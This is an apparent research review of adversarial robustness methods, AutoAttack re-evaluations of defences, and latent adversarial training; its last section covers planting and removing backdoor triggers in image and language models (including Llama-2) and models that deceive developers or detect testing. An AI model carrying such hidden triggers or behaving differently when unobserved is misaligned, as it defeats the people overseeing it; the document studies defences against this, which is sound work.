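| Dataset | Accuracy under Latent Attack | Accuracy under PGD | PGD steps | Best layer for Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.78% | 92.52% | 100 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% | 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% | 10 | 1 |

The differences on the two CIFAR sets are 5 and 14 test images out of 10,000. Going through a hidden layer found noticeably more failures only on MNIST, and the figures come from the best layer in each case.

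Under direct attack, the sub-networks generally became weaker with depth until the last few layers. The pixel attack, however, worked best through a layer near the input, where it differs least from ordinary PGD. This would be expected if most of the weakness in the deeper layers lay outside the reachable set. But the attack may also miss harmful changes that are within reach, because particular activations are harder to reproduce when more layers separate them from the pixels.

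In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu attach a small classifier to a hidden layer of the network under attack and train it to predict the image's class from the activations there. They then run PGD on the pixels to raise this classifier's loss, ignoring the network's own output. The attack doesn't have to match a particular target, because any pixel change that makes the hidden layer misleading about the class is enough.

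The hidden-layer attack was first tested on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, with ten steps against its 17th convolutional layer. On images of aeroplanes, the activations drifted further from their clean values with each later layer, and the network misclassified the images. The attack was then run for 100 steps against seven published defences that had reported high accuracy under PGD, including Zhang and Wang's feature scattering method. Images made by attacking an early block often fooled the full network, and several of the defences failed badly.

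The full attack adds techniques from other strong attacks, such as momentum and a different loss function. In 2021, it matched the best published result on a public leaderboard for attacks on a TRADES classifier.

Every attack in this experiment stays within the pixel budget, so each success is a failure of the whole network, not just of a sub-network. These successes also show why a low loss under PGD can mislead. When a network is very confident, the cross-entropy loss flattens out and its gradient can become too small to guide the search, even if the hidden activations are unstable. A classifier attached to a lower layer gives the search a usable gradient that bypasses the part of the network where the gradient vanishes.

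Against classifiers trained with standard PGD on the CIFAR datasets, the hidden-layer attack found few adversarial images that PGD had missed. It found many such images against defences whose output misled PGD. In these experiments, using hidden layers mainly gave a better way to search for pixel changes.

### When features share directions

Two recent papers try to explain why a small pixel change can have large effects inside a network. Both build on the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts, or "features", than a layer has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in feature space. With more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be perpendicular, so increasing one feature also changes others. An attacker could add up many of these side effects.

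Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, test this at the last layer, where the features are known. The score for class c is w_c · h, so the weights w_c give the direction of that class. They first solved a simplified case. If the early layers multiply the input by a matrix W, a pixel change μ moves the activations by Wμ and raises the score of class t relative to class s by

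(w_t − w_s) · Wμ

Under a Euclidean budget, this is largest when μ points along Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the two-multiplier example, that direction is (4, 0.5), so the attacker uses nearly the whole budget on the first pixel. In small synthetic networks, the attacks that PGD found were close to the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

In these networks, overlap between the class directions caused vulnerability. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change to the input that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. With two dimensions, raising the number of classes from two to eight cut robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%.

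They then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, with a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they computed two profiles with one entry per class:

- The input profile multiplies the pixel perturbation by the gradient of each class score, which estimates how much the attack pushes the image towards that class.
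- The latent profile is w_c · (w_t − w_s), the side effect on class c of moving the activations straight from s towards t.

They measured the correlation over all classes except s and t, whose entries the attack determines in advance. The correlations below are for attacks of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and the accuracy under attack comes from separate runs.

| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
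|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 13.8% |

An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the class directions. The headline correlation of 0.89 comes from a network that has to represent ten classes in two dimensions and misclassifies 40% of clean images. Low accuracy does not fully explain the high correlation, since a ResNet-50 with the same two-dimensional layer reached 94.5% accuracy and a correlation of 0.80. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

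The two profiles are also less independent than they look, because both contain w_c. The gradient of a class score is w_c passed back through the earlier layers, so the input profile equals w_c multiplied by the approximate change in the activations. The correlation therefore mostly tests whether the pixel attack moves the activations along the straight line from one class to the other. In two dimensions, the activations can deviate from that line in only one other direction. In ten dimensions, the class directions are nearly perpendicular, so the predicted side effects are small and there is little to correlate.

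Robustness to attack, shown in the last column, hardly changes. The network with the most overlap resisted 11.5% of attacks and the one with the least resisted 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images did fall along with clean accuracy, so Stevinson and colleagues take the result as evidence that the vulnerability is not simply a loss of capacity. But if overlap between class directions were the main cause, widening the layer should have helped more. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and their main experiments cover only the last layer.

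*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies the intermediate layers. The features there have no labels, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, networks that express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They counted the active directions in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using 100,000 images for each condition.

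| Stage of the network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Images attacked with FGSM activate more features than clean images in the early stages, but the difference almost disappears by the last stage. With PGD, the difference grows with depth, and attacked images activate 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage. A correction in September 2025 fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. The growth under PGD fits Gorton and Lewis's account, in which an attacker exploits overlap at each layer and passes the result on to the next.

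Another possible explanation for the counts is that an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations needs more directions to describe any unfamiliar activations, whether or not an attack produced them. Gorton and Lewis did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size or report how often each attack fooled the network. A pixel attack also need not spread activity widely, since Sabour and colleagues' altered images produced activations as sparse as those of natural images. Their search was designed to imitate a real image, while PGD is designed only to raise the loss.

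Gorton and Lewis also examined how pixel training changes the hidden layers. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, adversarial training on the inputs reduced the overlap between features, and the ordinary network they examined in detail had about twice as much overlap as its robust counterpart. In ResNet-18, autoencoders limited to the same number of active directions reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. They interpret this as less superposition, though a network whose activations varied in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that less overlap made ResNet-18 more robust. Neither paper tests a network trained with hidden-layer perturbations, so it remains unclear from these papers whether such training also reduces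 overlap.

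## Did the reported gains survive stronger attacks?

Most of LAT's gain on CIFAR-10 survived AutoAttack, an independent test, but other defences that work through hidden features lost much or all of their reported robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack in 2020 on 49 published classifiers, not counting those with random components, and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

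Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

### Why PGD can overstate robustness

PGD normally uses the same step size throughout. The search can overshoot peaks in the loss if the steps are too large, or get stuck at a nearby local maximum if they are too small. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps for most step sizes, so a test with 1,000 steps may be barely stronger than one with 50. The best step size also varied between classifiers.

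Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

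The loss function can do more damage than the step size. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

where z_i is the score for class i and p_i its probability. When the classifier is almost certain, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the scores for an image are (2, 0, 0), which gives the first class a probability of 0.79. Multiplying all of the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its prediction for any image, but it reduces the probability of each wrong class in this example to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computer rounds it to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The network is no more robust than before, just as enlarging hidden activations does not make it more robust to pixel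 attacks.

Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 classifier from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), and that dividing the classifier's scores by a constant was alone enough to make PGD work much better. APGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%.

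They therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For an image of the first class, scores of (5, 3, 0) give a loss of −2/5, and scores of (500, 300, 0) give the same loss. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

Across 43 classifiers, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD with the same loss lowered it to 54.00%, and APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. On average, changing the loss reduced accuracy about six times as much as adapting the step size.

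### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at a particular wrong class, repeated for the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also aims at nine classes in turn.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to the image and keeps the ones that help. It uses only the network's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

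An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are the same for every classifier, so nobody can tune the test to favour a defence, deliberately or not.

Each of the four attacks substantially overestimates robust accuracy on some networks. Compared with the strongest of the four on the same network, the estimate from cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points too high, from Square Attack up to 70 and from FAB up to 59. The estimate from the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points too high.

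*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) shows why an evaluation should include an attack that doesn't use gradients. Its defence keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch units on or off, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide to where it is high. The reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples, and APGD with cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy to 39.99%, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

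Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and stronger tests exist. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) builds ensembles automatically by repeatedly adding the attack that fools the most additional images per step of computation. On 45 leading defences, these ensembles matched or beat existing ones in all but one case, and in 29 cases they found a lower robust accuracy than any previously reported.

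### What remained of LAT's lead

Under AutoAttack, the LAT network scored 3.9 points below its reported figure, and Mądry and colleagues' network scored 3.0 points below its own. This reduced LAT's lead from 6.0 points to 5.1. The table compares the two networks with two other classifiers that also trained on pixel attacks.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Network | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
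|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| LAT | WRN-34-10 | 87.80% | 53.04% | 49.12% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |

(The TRADES figures are for a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.)

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since the networks have the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy. Both networks lost a few points under the stronger attacks, mainly because the original tests relied on PGD. The size of the lead still depends on the loss, at 7.1 points under cross-entropy APGD and 4.9 under the targeted DLR attack.

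The third row makes it harder to attribute those five points to the hidden-layer attack. Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50, released in 2019 with a software library for adversarial training, is a smaller network than LAT's but scored 0.13 points higher. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues reported 48.18% under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10 without their activation module. That model has the same architecture as LAT's and scored only 0.9 points lower.

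Adversarial training on pixels can evidently produce results several points apart, depending on training length, learning-rate schedule and stopping point. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network was at the low end of that range. Kumari and colleagues' controls ruled out extra training time as the source of LAT's gain, but the controls began from the same weak starting point as LAT, and Croce and Hein did not re-test them.

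LAT appears to have improved the network it started from, but it is an open question whether it would improve a better-trained network nearly as much. Fine-tuning such a network in the same way would have answered this. TRADES, also from 2019, was four points more robust than LAT without perturbing hidden layers, though its clean accuracy was about three points lower.

### Defences that reshaped the features

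Three other defences from 2019 used hidden features differently, and they fared much worse. The table shows the results from each part of AutoAttack. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the last is for MNIST at 0.3.

| Defence | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 87.80% | 53.04% | 51.80% | 49.15% | 49.54% | 58.20% | 49.12% |
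| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Kernelized mapping | 98.86% | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

**Feature scattering**, Zhang and Wang's method, alters pixels to push a batch's features away from their original positions, as measured by optimal transport distance. That distance can be zero even when the changes cause misclassification. Suppose a cat's features sit at 0 on a line and a dog's at 10. If an attack swaps them, the classifier gets both images wrong, but the set of positions is still {0, 10}, so the distance between the original and altered sets is zero. Maximizing this distance therefore doesn't steer the search toward swaps.

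The cross-entropy attack was useless as a check on this network. Even with self-adjusting steps, it left accuracy at 64.42%, above the reported figure. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy further, a typical sign of gradient masking. APGD with an untargeted DLR loss reduced it to 48.96%, and targeting particular classes reduced it to 37.29%. The network retains real robustness, but its accuracy under attack is 7.4 points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network.

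*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) adds a term to the training loss that groups the hidden activations of each class together and pushes different classes apart. This is meant to stop a small change to an image from moving its activations into another class's region.

The term controls where the activations of training images lie but, like hidden-layer perturbation on its own, doesn't stop the early layers from becoming more sensitive to the pixels. Here APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss alone cut accuracy to 8.16%, which suggests that the published figure came from an attack with too few steps or a poor step size rather than from vanishing gradients.

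**Kernelized mapping.** Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, pass a network's features through radial basis functions. Each function responds according to how close the features are to a learned centre, using a learned distance measure. The aim is again to keep the classes well apart.

A function of this kind is almost flat far from its centre. With a response of e^(−d²), a point at distance d = 5 produces about 10⁻¹¹, and the slope there is nearly as small. This may be why gradients were of so little use to attacks. Croce and Hein report that, with the cross-entropy loss, fixed-step PGD beat APGD on this network, but mainly when the step size was twice the budget, where PGD behaves more like random search than gradient ascent. Square Attack, which is a random search, fooled the network on every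 test image.

### What the survivors have in common

LAT kept a pixel attack in its training loop, as did *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which combines adversarial training with a loss that groups the hidden features of attacked images by class. The 2019 method scored 47.41% under AutoAttack, down from a reported 50.03%.

Croce and Hein's tests of a 2020 method by Pang and colleagues come close to a controlled comparison. Like Mustafa and colleagues' method, it changes the training loss so that features gather around a centre for each class. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00% for a ResNet-110 trained without adversarial training, and from 55.0% to 43.48% for a ResNet-32 trained with it. The remaining robustness evidently came from adversarial training, though the two networks also differ in depth.

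A feature-based method can fail under stronger attacks even if it also trains on strong pixel attacks. Another study found that a k-winners-take-all network kept only 0.16% accuracy despite adversarial training. An ensemble method that Pang and colleagues published in 2019 scored 1.02% with adversarial training and 0.00% without it, at a budget of only 0.02. If a network's gradients mislead the attack used in training, the attack produces images that are not very harmful, and the network learns little from them.

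So training has to include an effective pixel attack. This rule fits all the cases above, but there are fewer than ten, they use different networks, and Croce and Hein tested only models they could obtain or retrain. The rule is a sensible warning about untested defences, but it is weak evidence on whether a hidden-layer attack adds anything once the pixel attack is effective.

### Robust accuracy now

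RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved against it. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model by the second measure was a WRN-94-16 from 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. LAT ranked 76th of the 98 defended models, still at 49.12%.

Much of the progress comes from more training data. The ten leading entries all rely on 20 to 300 million generated images, either directly or through a model they build on. One 2024 method reached 57.09% with a WRN-34-10 and no extra images, and 67.73% with a somewhat smaller WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images. Image quality seems to matter too. A WRN-28-10 scored 63.38% in 2021 with 100 million images, and 67.31% in 2023 with 20 million from better diffusion models. Larger networks help less. With 300 million images, a WRN-82-8 reached 71.59%,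 about two points below the larger WRN-94-16.

Generative models have thus become central to robustness on CIFAR-10. The leading entries use them to produce more training images, whereas on-manifold training searches the generator's latent codes for adversarial ones.

Scale has had a similar effect on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, from a model with one billion parameters trained on one billion images.

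Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture and found that the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on average. The gap was 7.9 points for the 41 models whose architecture matched exactly.

None of the ten leading entries is listed as attacking hidden layers during training. Two of them alter hidden features with MeanSparse. After adversarial training, this method replaces activations close to their average with the average itself, which blocks small disturbances. An older entry, ranked 16th, adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. The table shows how each modified network performed against an attack designed for it. The "before" column gives the lowest known accuracy of the original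 network, and the CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset.

| Modification | Dataset and network | Before | After, AutoAttack | After, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
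| Differential-equation block | CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the modification seemed to help under AutoAttack but left the network slightly worse than before under the adapted attack. MeanSparse flattens part of each activation's range, so the gradient there is zero. The adapted attack runs the network unchanged but substitutes a smoother function for the flat part when it computes gradients. Against the differential-equation block, reusing adversarial images made for the original network was enough.

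These cases also show the limits of a fixed test. Bunzel's July 2026 study uses plain AutoAttack, so it still ranks the first MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28% robust accuracy.

A low ranking for LAT is weak evidence about whether training with hidden-layer attacks works, because LAT trained on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images and the top-ranked models trained on hundreds or thousands of times as many. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes no model that combines hidden-layer attacks with generated data on that scale.

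## What did AI safety researchers take from this work?

AI safety researchers took the min-max training recipe from the vision work and applied it to a different kind of failure, one for which nobody can find a triggering input. They reasoned that one can still search the network's hidden states for activations that would cause the failure. Casper and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in 2024. They cite the vision methods of Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, Kumari and colleagues, and Park and Lee, and credit online posts by the safety researchers Paul Christiano (2019), Evan Hubinger (2019) and Adam Jermyn (2022).

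### Failures that no input search can find

Christiano was concerned with systems so capable that a single failure could do irreversible damage. Good average behaviour is not enough for such a system. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) includes a simple calculation of how much risk testing leaves. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n test inputs and will meet m more inputs of the same kind in use. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

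m / (m + n + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is still about one half. Bringing that chance below 1% takes about a hundred times as many tests as uses. The calculation also assumes that use resembles testing, which doesn't hold if the model can tell the two apart.

Adversarial training fixes only the kinds of failure that its search finds. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise text in which someone gets injured, partly on adversarial examples that people had written with software help. Afterwards, people using the same software took 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13.

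Christiano gives an example of a failure that no input search could find. A model might behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knows, and behave badly from then on. Even someone who understood this rule perfectly could not write down an input that triggers it. But if someone published the factors, the model would misbehave once it saw them.

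A search over hidden states can expose a failure that no available input triggers, as a one-unit example shows. Suppose a hidden unit s outputs 1 when the factors appear in the input and 0 otherwise, and the network misbehaves when the score 10s − 5 is positive. On every available input, s is 0 and the score is −5. The gradient for the weight 10 is proportional to s, so it is also zero, and ordinary training never changes that weight. Adding 1 directly to s raises the score to 5 and exposes the failure. The gradient is then nonzero, so training can lower the weight to, say, 4. With that weight, the score is −1 even if the factors appear, and no one needs to know the factors to make this change.

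As in the vision work, an adversarial search over hidden states can also find states that no input would produce. For example, a network that plays a game might have a unit that represents its opponent's next move. Feeding that unit's signal into the part that picks the network's own moves could produce terrible behaviour, though no real game would cause this. Training against that state uses up capacity and might damage a useful skill.

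Hubinger's answer was to weigh each situation by how likely it is. In his scheme, which follows Christiano's suggestion, the adversary describes a situation α instead of producing an input, and the model pays the penalty

P(α occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α)

The penalty for a situation is the probability that it arises multiplied by the probability that the model misbehaves in it. This is the probability that both happen, so it can never exceed the model's total probability of misbehaving. For example, the penalty is 0.0005 if the situation arises once in a thousand uses and the model misbehaves in it half the time. It is zero if the situation can never arise, however bad the behaviour would be.

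The difficulty is finding an overseer that can estimate the two probabilities. Hubinger proposed using an "amplified" version of the model, a stronger overseer built from the model itself with people involved at least at the start. He concluded that the scheme depends on tools for understanding a network's internals, which did not exist in the form he needed. Hidden-layer perturbation is practical because it needs no such overseer. A gradient finds the harmful state, and a distance limit replaces the estimate of how likely that state is to occur. Distance is a crude substitute, though, because a state very close to a real one may be impossible, and a state that will occur later may be far from anything in the training data.

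### Limits on the adversary

Jermyn's version is closer to the methods in this literature. He called it latent adversarial training, the name Kumari and colleagues had given their fine-tuning method in 2019. One model, the Agent, does the task. An adversary, the Surgeon, can read and change the Agent's activations, for example by adding 5 to one neuron. Training teaches the Agent to behave well despite the change. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure because a complicated adversary might itself be unsafe.

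Jermyn saw that an unrestricted Surgeon would always win. If the aim is a language model that never outputs a particular word, the Surgeon can shift the last layer's activations towards that word, and the Agent has no layers left to counteract the change. He therefore proposed keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change only a small share of a layer's activations (perhaps 10%), and limiting the size of each change. The limits could loosen as the Agent improved. Casper and colleagues' method kept the limit on size but not on the share of activations.

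Jermyn also thought the method could work only early in training. A model that had already learned to deceive its developers might spread the relevant computation so widely that no simple change would reveal it. Training would therefore have to remove the deceptive rule while it was still a recognisable switch.

One objection is that the training itself might push a network towards scrambled computations, since these would also defeat the search. The image experiments suggest that this could happen without any deliberate control by the network. When FGSM training collapses, the network learns to defeat the one-step search by ordinary gradient descent. A Surgeon with a weak search could produce the same result. This weakens the common reply that a network can't easily steer its own training because it would have to know and deliberately control its activations.

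### Eight triggers in an image classifier

To test the idea, Casper and colleagues planted failures in a network and tried to remove them without using the triggers that caused them. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a poisoned copy of ImageNet until it had learned eight trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a network give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. Four of the triggers were patches of 64 × 64 pixels, and the other four were natural features that some of the photographs already contained. They chose the wrong label for each trigger at random.

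They then fine-tuned the network on clean ImageNet images for one epoch, in one of three ways:

- with PGD on the pixels,
- with PGD on the activations of a hidden layer, or
- with random changes to the same hidden layer, of the same size as the PGD changes.

Casper and colleagues tested the resulting models on clean images, on images carrying the triggers, and on images altered by 18 kinds of attack. The attacks came from a set of 20 that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2019 for measuring robustness to unforeseen adversaries. Casper and colleagues left out FGSM and PGD because pixel-space adversarial training had used that type of attack.

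Casper and colleagues ran each method with several perturbation budgets and evaluated several checkpoints from each run. They compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on one of them. Suppose three checkpoints change clean accuracy by −1, −2 and −3 points and robust accuracy by +4, +6 and +5. The third is off the frontier because the second does better on both. A larger area under the frontier means a method offers better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

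On all the image tests, every checkpoint on the combined frontier came from hidden-layer training. Hidden-layer training improved the area under the curve by 68% more than pixel training did for the 18 attacks, 68% more for the patch trojans and 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. An improvement 68% larger means that if pixel training had enlarged an area by 10 units, hidden-layer training would have enlarged it by 16.8. These percentages do not measure how many more images were classified correctly.

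The baseline may also make the 68% look larger than it is. Most checkpoints from most of the pixel-training runs were less robust to the 18 attacks than the network had been before. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that pixel training could improve robustness to their attacks, but Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, since some of their own runs showed this too. Still, if pixel training improved robustness only slightly, an improvement 68% larger could also be small. One epoch of pixel training, starting from an ordinary network, is also a much weaker baseline than the pixel-trained networks on RobustBench.

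The difference for natural features was probably tiny because the clean training images included correctly labeled photographs containing those features, which gave all three methods examples that contradicted the trojan. No clean photograph contained the patches, so the patch result is the better test of whether hidden-layer training can remove a failure without examples of its trigger.

### Where the attack was applied

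Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one for its high clean and robust performance. Pixel training involves no choice of layer, so the comparison somewhat favours hidden-layer training. Their claim is therefore about the best layer, not hidden layers in general.

In the ResNet-50, the chosen layer came after all the residual blocks, with only average pooling and one linear layer after it. This is almost exactly the position that Jermyn wanted to forbid and that Goodfellow and colleagues had found unhelpful in 2014. Both remaining operations are linear. Apart from the effect of clipping, the most that a perturbation of a given size can shift the gap between two class scores is therefore the same for every image and depends only on the last layer's weights. Training against such perturbations is close to requiring a wider margin between the scores on every image.

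That fits badly with the motivation for the method. Casper and colleagues hypothesise that hidden perturbations can activate the circuitry behind a failure without the input that triggers it. In this network, any circuitry that detects a patch lies below the perturbed layer, so the search could not reach it, though it could imitate the detector's effect on the final activations. The outer training step then updates all the weights, including the detector's, but wider margins seem at least as likely an explanation as hidden circuits. Perturbing an early layer of the same network with the same care would help to separate the two explanations.

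### An alternative that stays in pixel space

Before Casper and colleagues, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi had also tried to defend image models against attacks not seen in training. In 2020, they proposed perceptual adversarial training, in which the attack still alters pixels but is limited by a perceptual distance instead of the usual norm. This distance estimates how different two images look by comparing the activations they produce in a neural network.

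Perceptual adversarial training uses hidden layers to measure a change to the image, while latent adversarial training changes the hidden layers directly. Because the perceptual method trains on altered images, it avoids activations that no image could produce and makes the early layers more robust too. However, it must run the whole network at every step of the search, and it can only find failures that some nearby image triggers, so it can't search for a trojan whose trigger looks nothing like the clean image. The ResNet-50 experiment compares latent adversarial training only with PGD and random noise, so it doesn't show whether perturbing activations works better than a well-designed pixel method against unforeseen attacks.

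### Weaker results on text

The text experiments followed the same plan, except that ordinary adversarial training perturbed the word vectors. None of the methods trained on adversarial text.

For classification, Casper and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained language model, and Ziegler and colleagues' injury data. They planted eight trojans by adding 250 copies each of eight mislabelled examples, and tested robustness on human-written adversarial texts. For text generation, they used Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They first trained it to behave undesirably by fine-tuning it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with eight keywords that each triggered a nonsense string. They then fine-tuned it on desirable examples only. They ran this experiment on two datasets, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and BeaverTails, a collection of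 answers labelled harmless or harmful.

| Task | Layer perturbed | Robustness to attacks or undesirable text | Removal of trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ResNet-50 | After the last residual block | 68% greater improvement | 68% greater (patches), 1.5% greater (natural features) |
| Injury classification | 3 of 24 | 1.1% greater | 1.0% greater |
| Generation, Anthropic data | 4 of 32 | No clear difference | Hidden-layer training ahead |
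| Generation, BeaverTails | 4 of 32 | Hidden-layer training ahead | Word-vector training ahead |

The two differences on injury classification are close to zero, although hidden-layer training did best among the models that balanced clean and robust performance most evenly. In the generation experiments, the same eight trojans gave opposite results on the two datasets. The method gives no reason to expect this, and two datasets are too few to show which result is typical.

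The generation results also use loss as the measure, and a higher loss on harmful text means that the model is less likely to write that particular text. It does not show how often the model would comply with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

The most worrying result was that training sometimes strengthened a trojan. In some configurations and at some stopping points, fine-tuning Llama-2 on clean data with hidden-layer attacks, word-vector attacks or random noise made the nonsense strings more likely after their keywords. Hubinger and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2024, when adversarial training entrenched a trojan in a language model. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether training has weakened or strengthened the trojan.

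Casper and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training generally beats ordinary adversarial training but is less predictable and takes more effort to configure. It is sensitive to the choice of layer, and they know of no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

### What carried over and what did not

AI safety researchers kept the min-max objective unchanged and still solved it by alternating PGD with gradient descent. They also kept the control with random perturbations, which Kumari and colleagues had used in 2019. They continued to sweep over layers because the vision work had produced no rule for choosing one, and the best layer was sometimes early and sometimes late. Casper and colleagues' rule of thumb was to perturb the first layer after the convolutions in an image classifier and a fairly early layer in a language model.

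The problem of scale carried over as well, and it is harder to detect here. In the one-unit example, suppose the network signalled the factors with s = 10 instead of 1 and used a weight of 1, so that the score was s − 5. The network would behave identically on every input, but a search allowed to add 1 to s would reach a score of only −4 and miss the failure. In an image classifier, a pixel attack can expose such a mistake, but no other attack is available here.

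The threat model changed most when safety researchers adopted this work. In vision, the pixel budget defines the set of hidden states that training has to cover. Safety researchers have no such set, because the inputs a deployed system will meet are open-ended. For example, a 64 × 64 patch covers about 8% of a standard 224 × 224 image and can change those pixels completely, so there is no reason to expect the activations to stay close to the clean ones. Perturbing hidden states in this setting relies on the unproven assumption that making a network more stable near states it has seen will also improve its behavior in unfamiliar ones.

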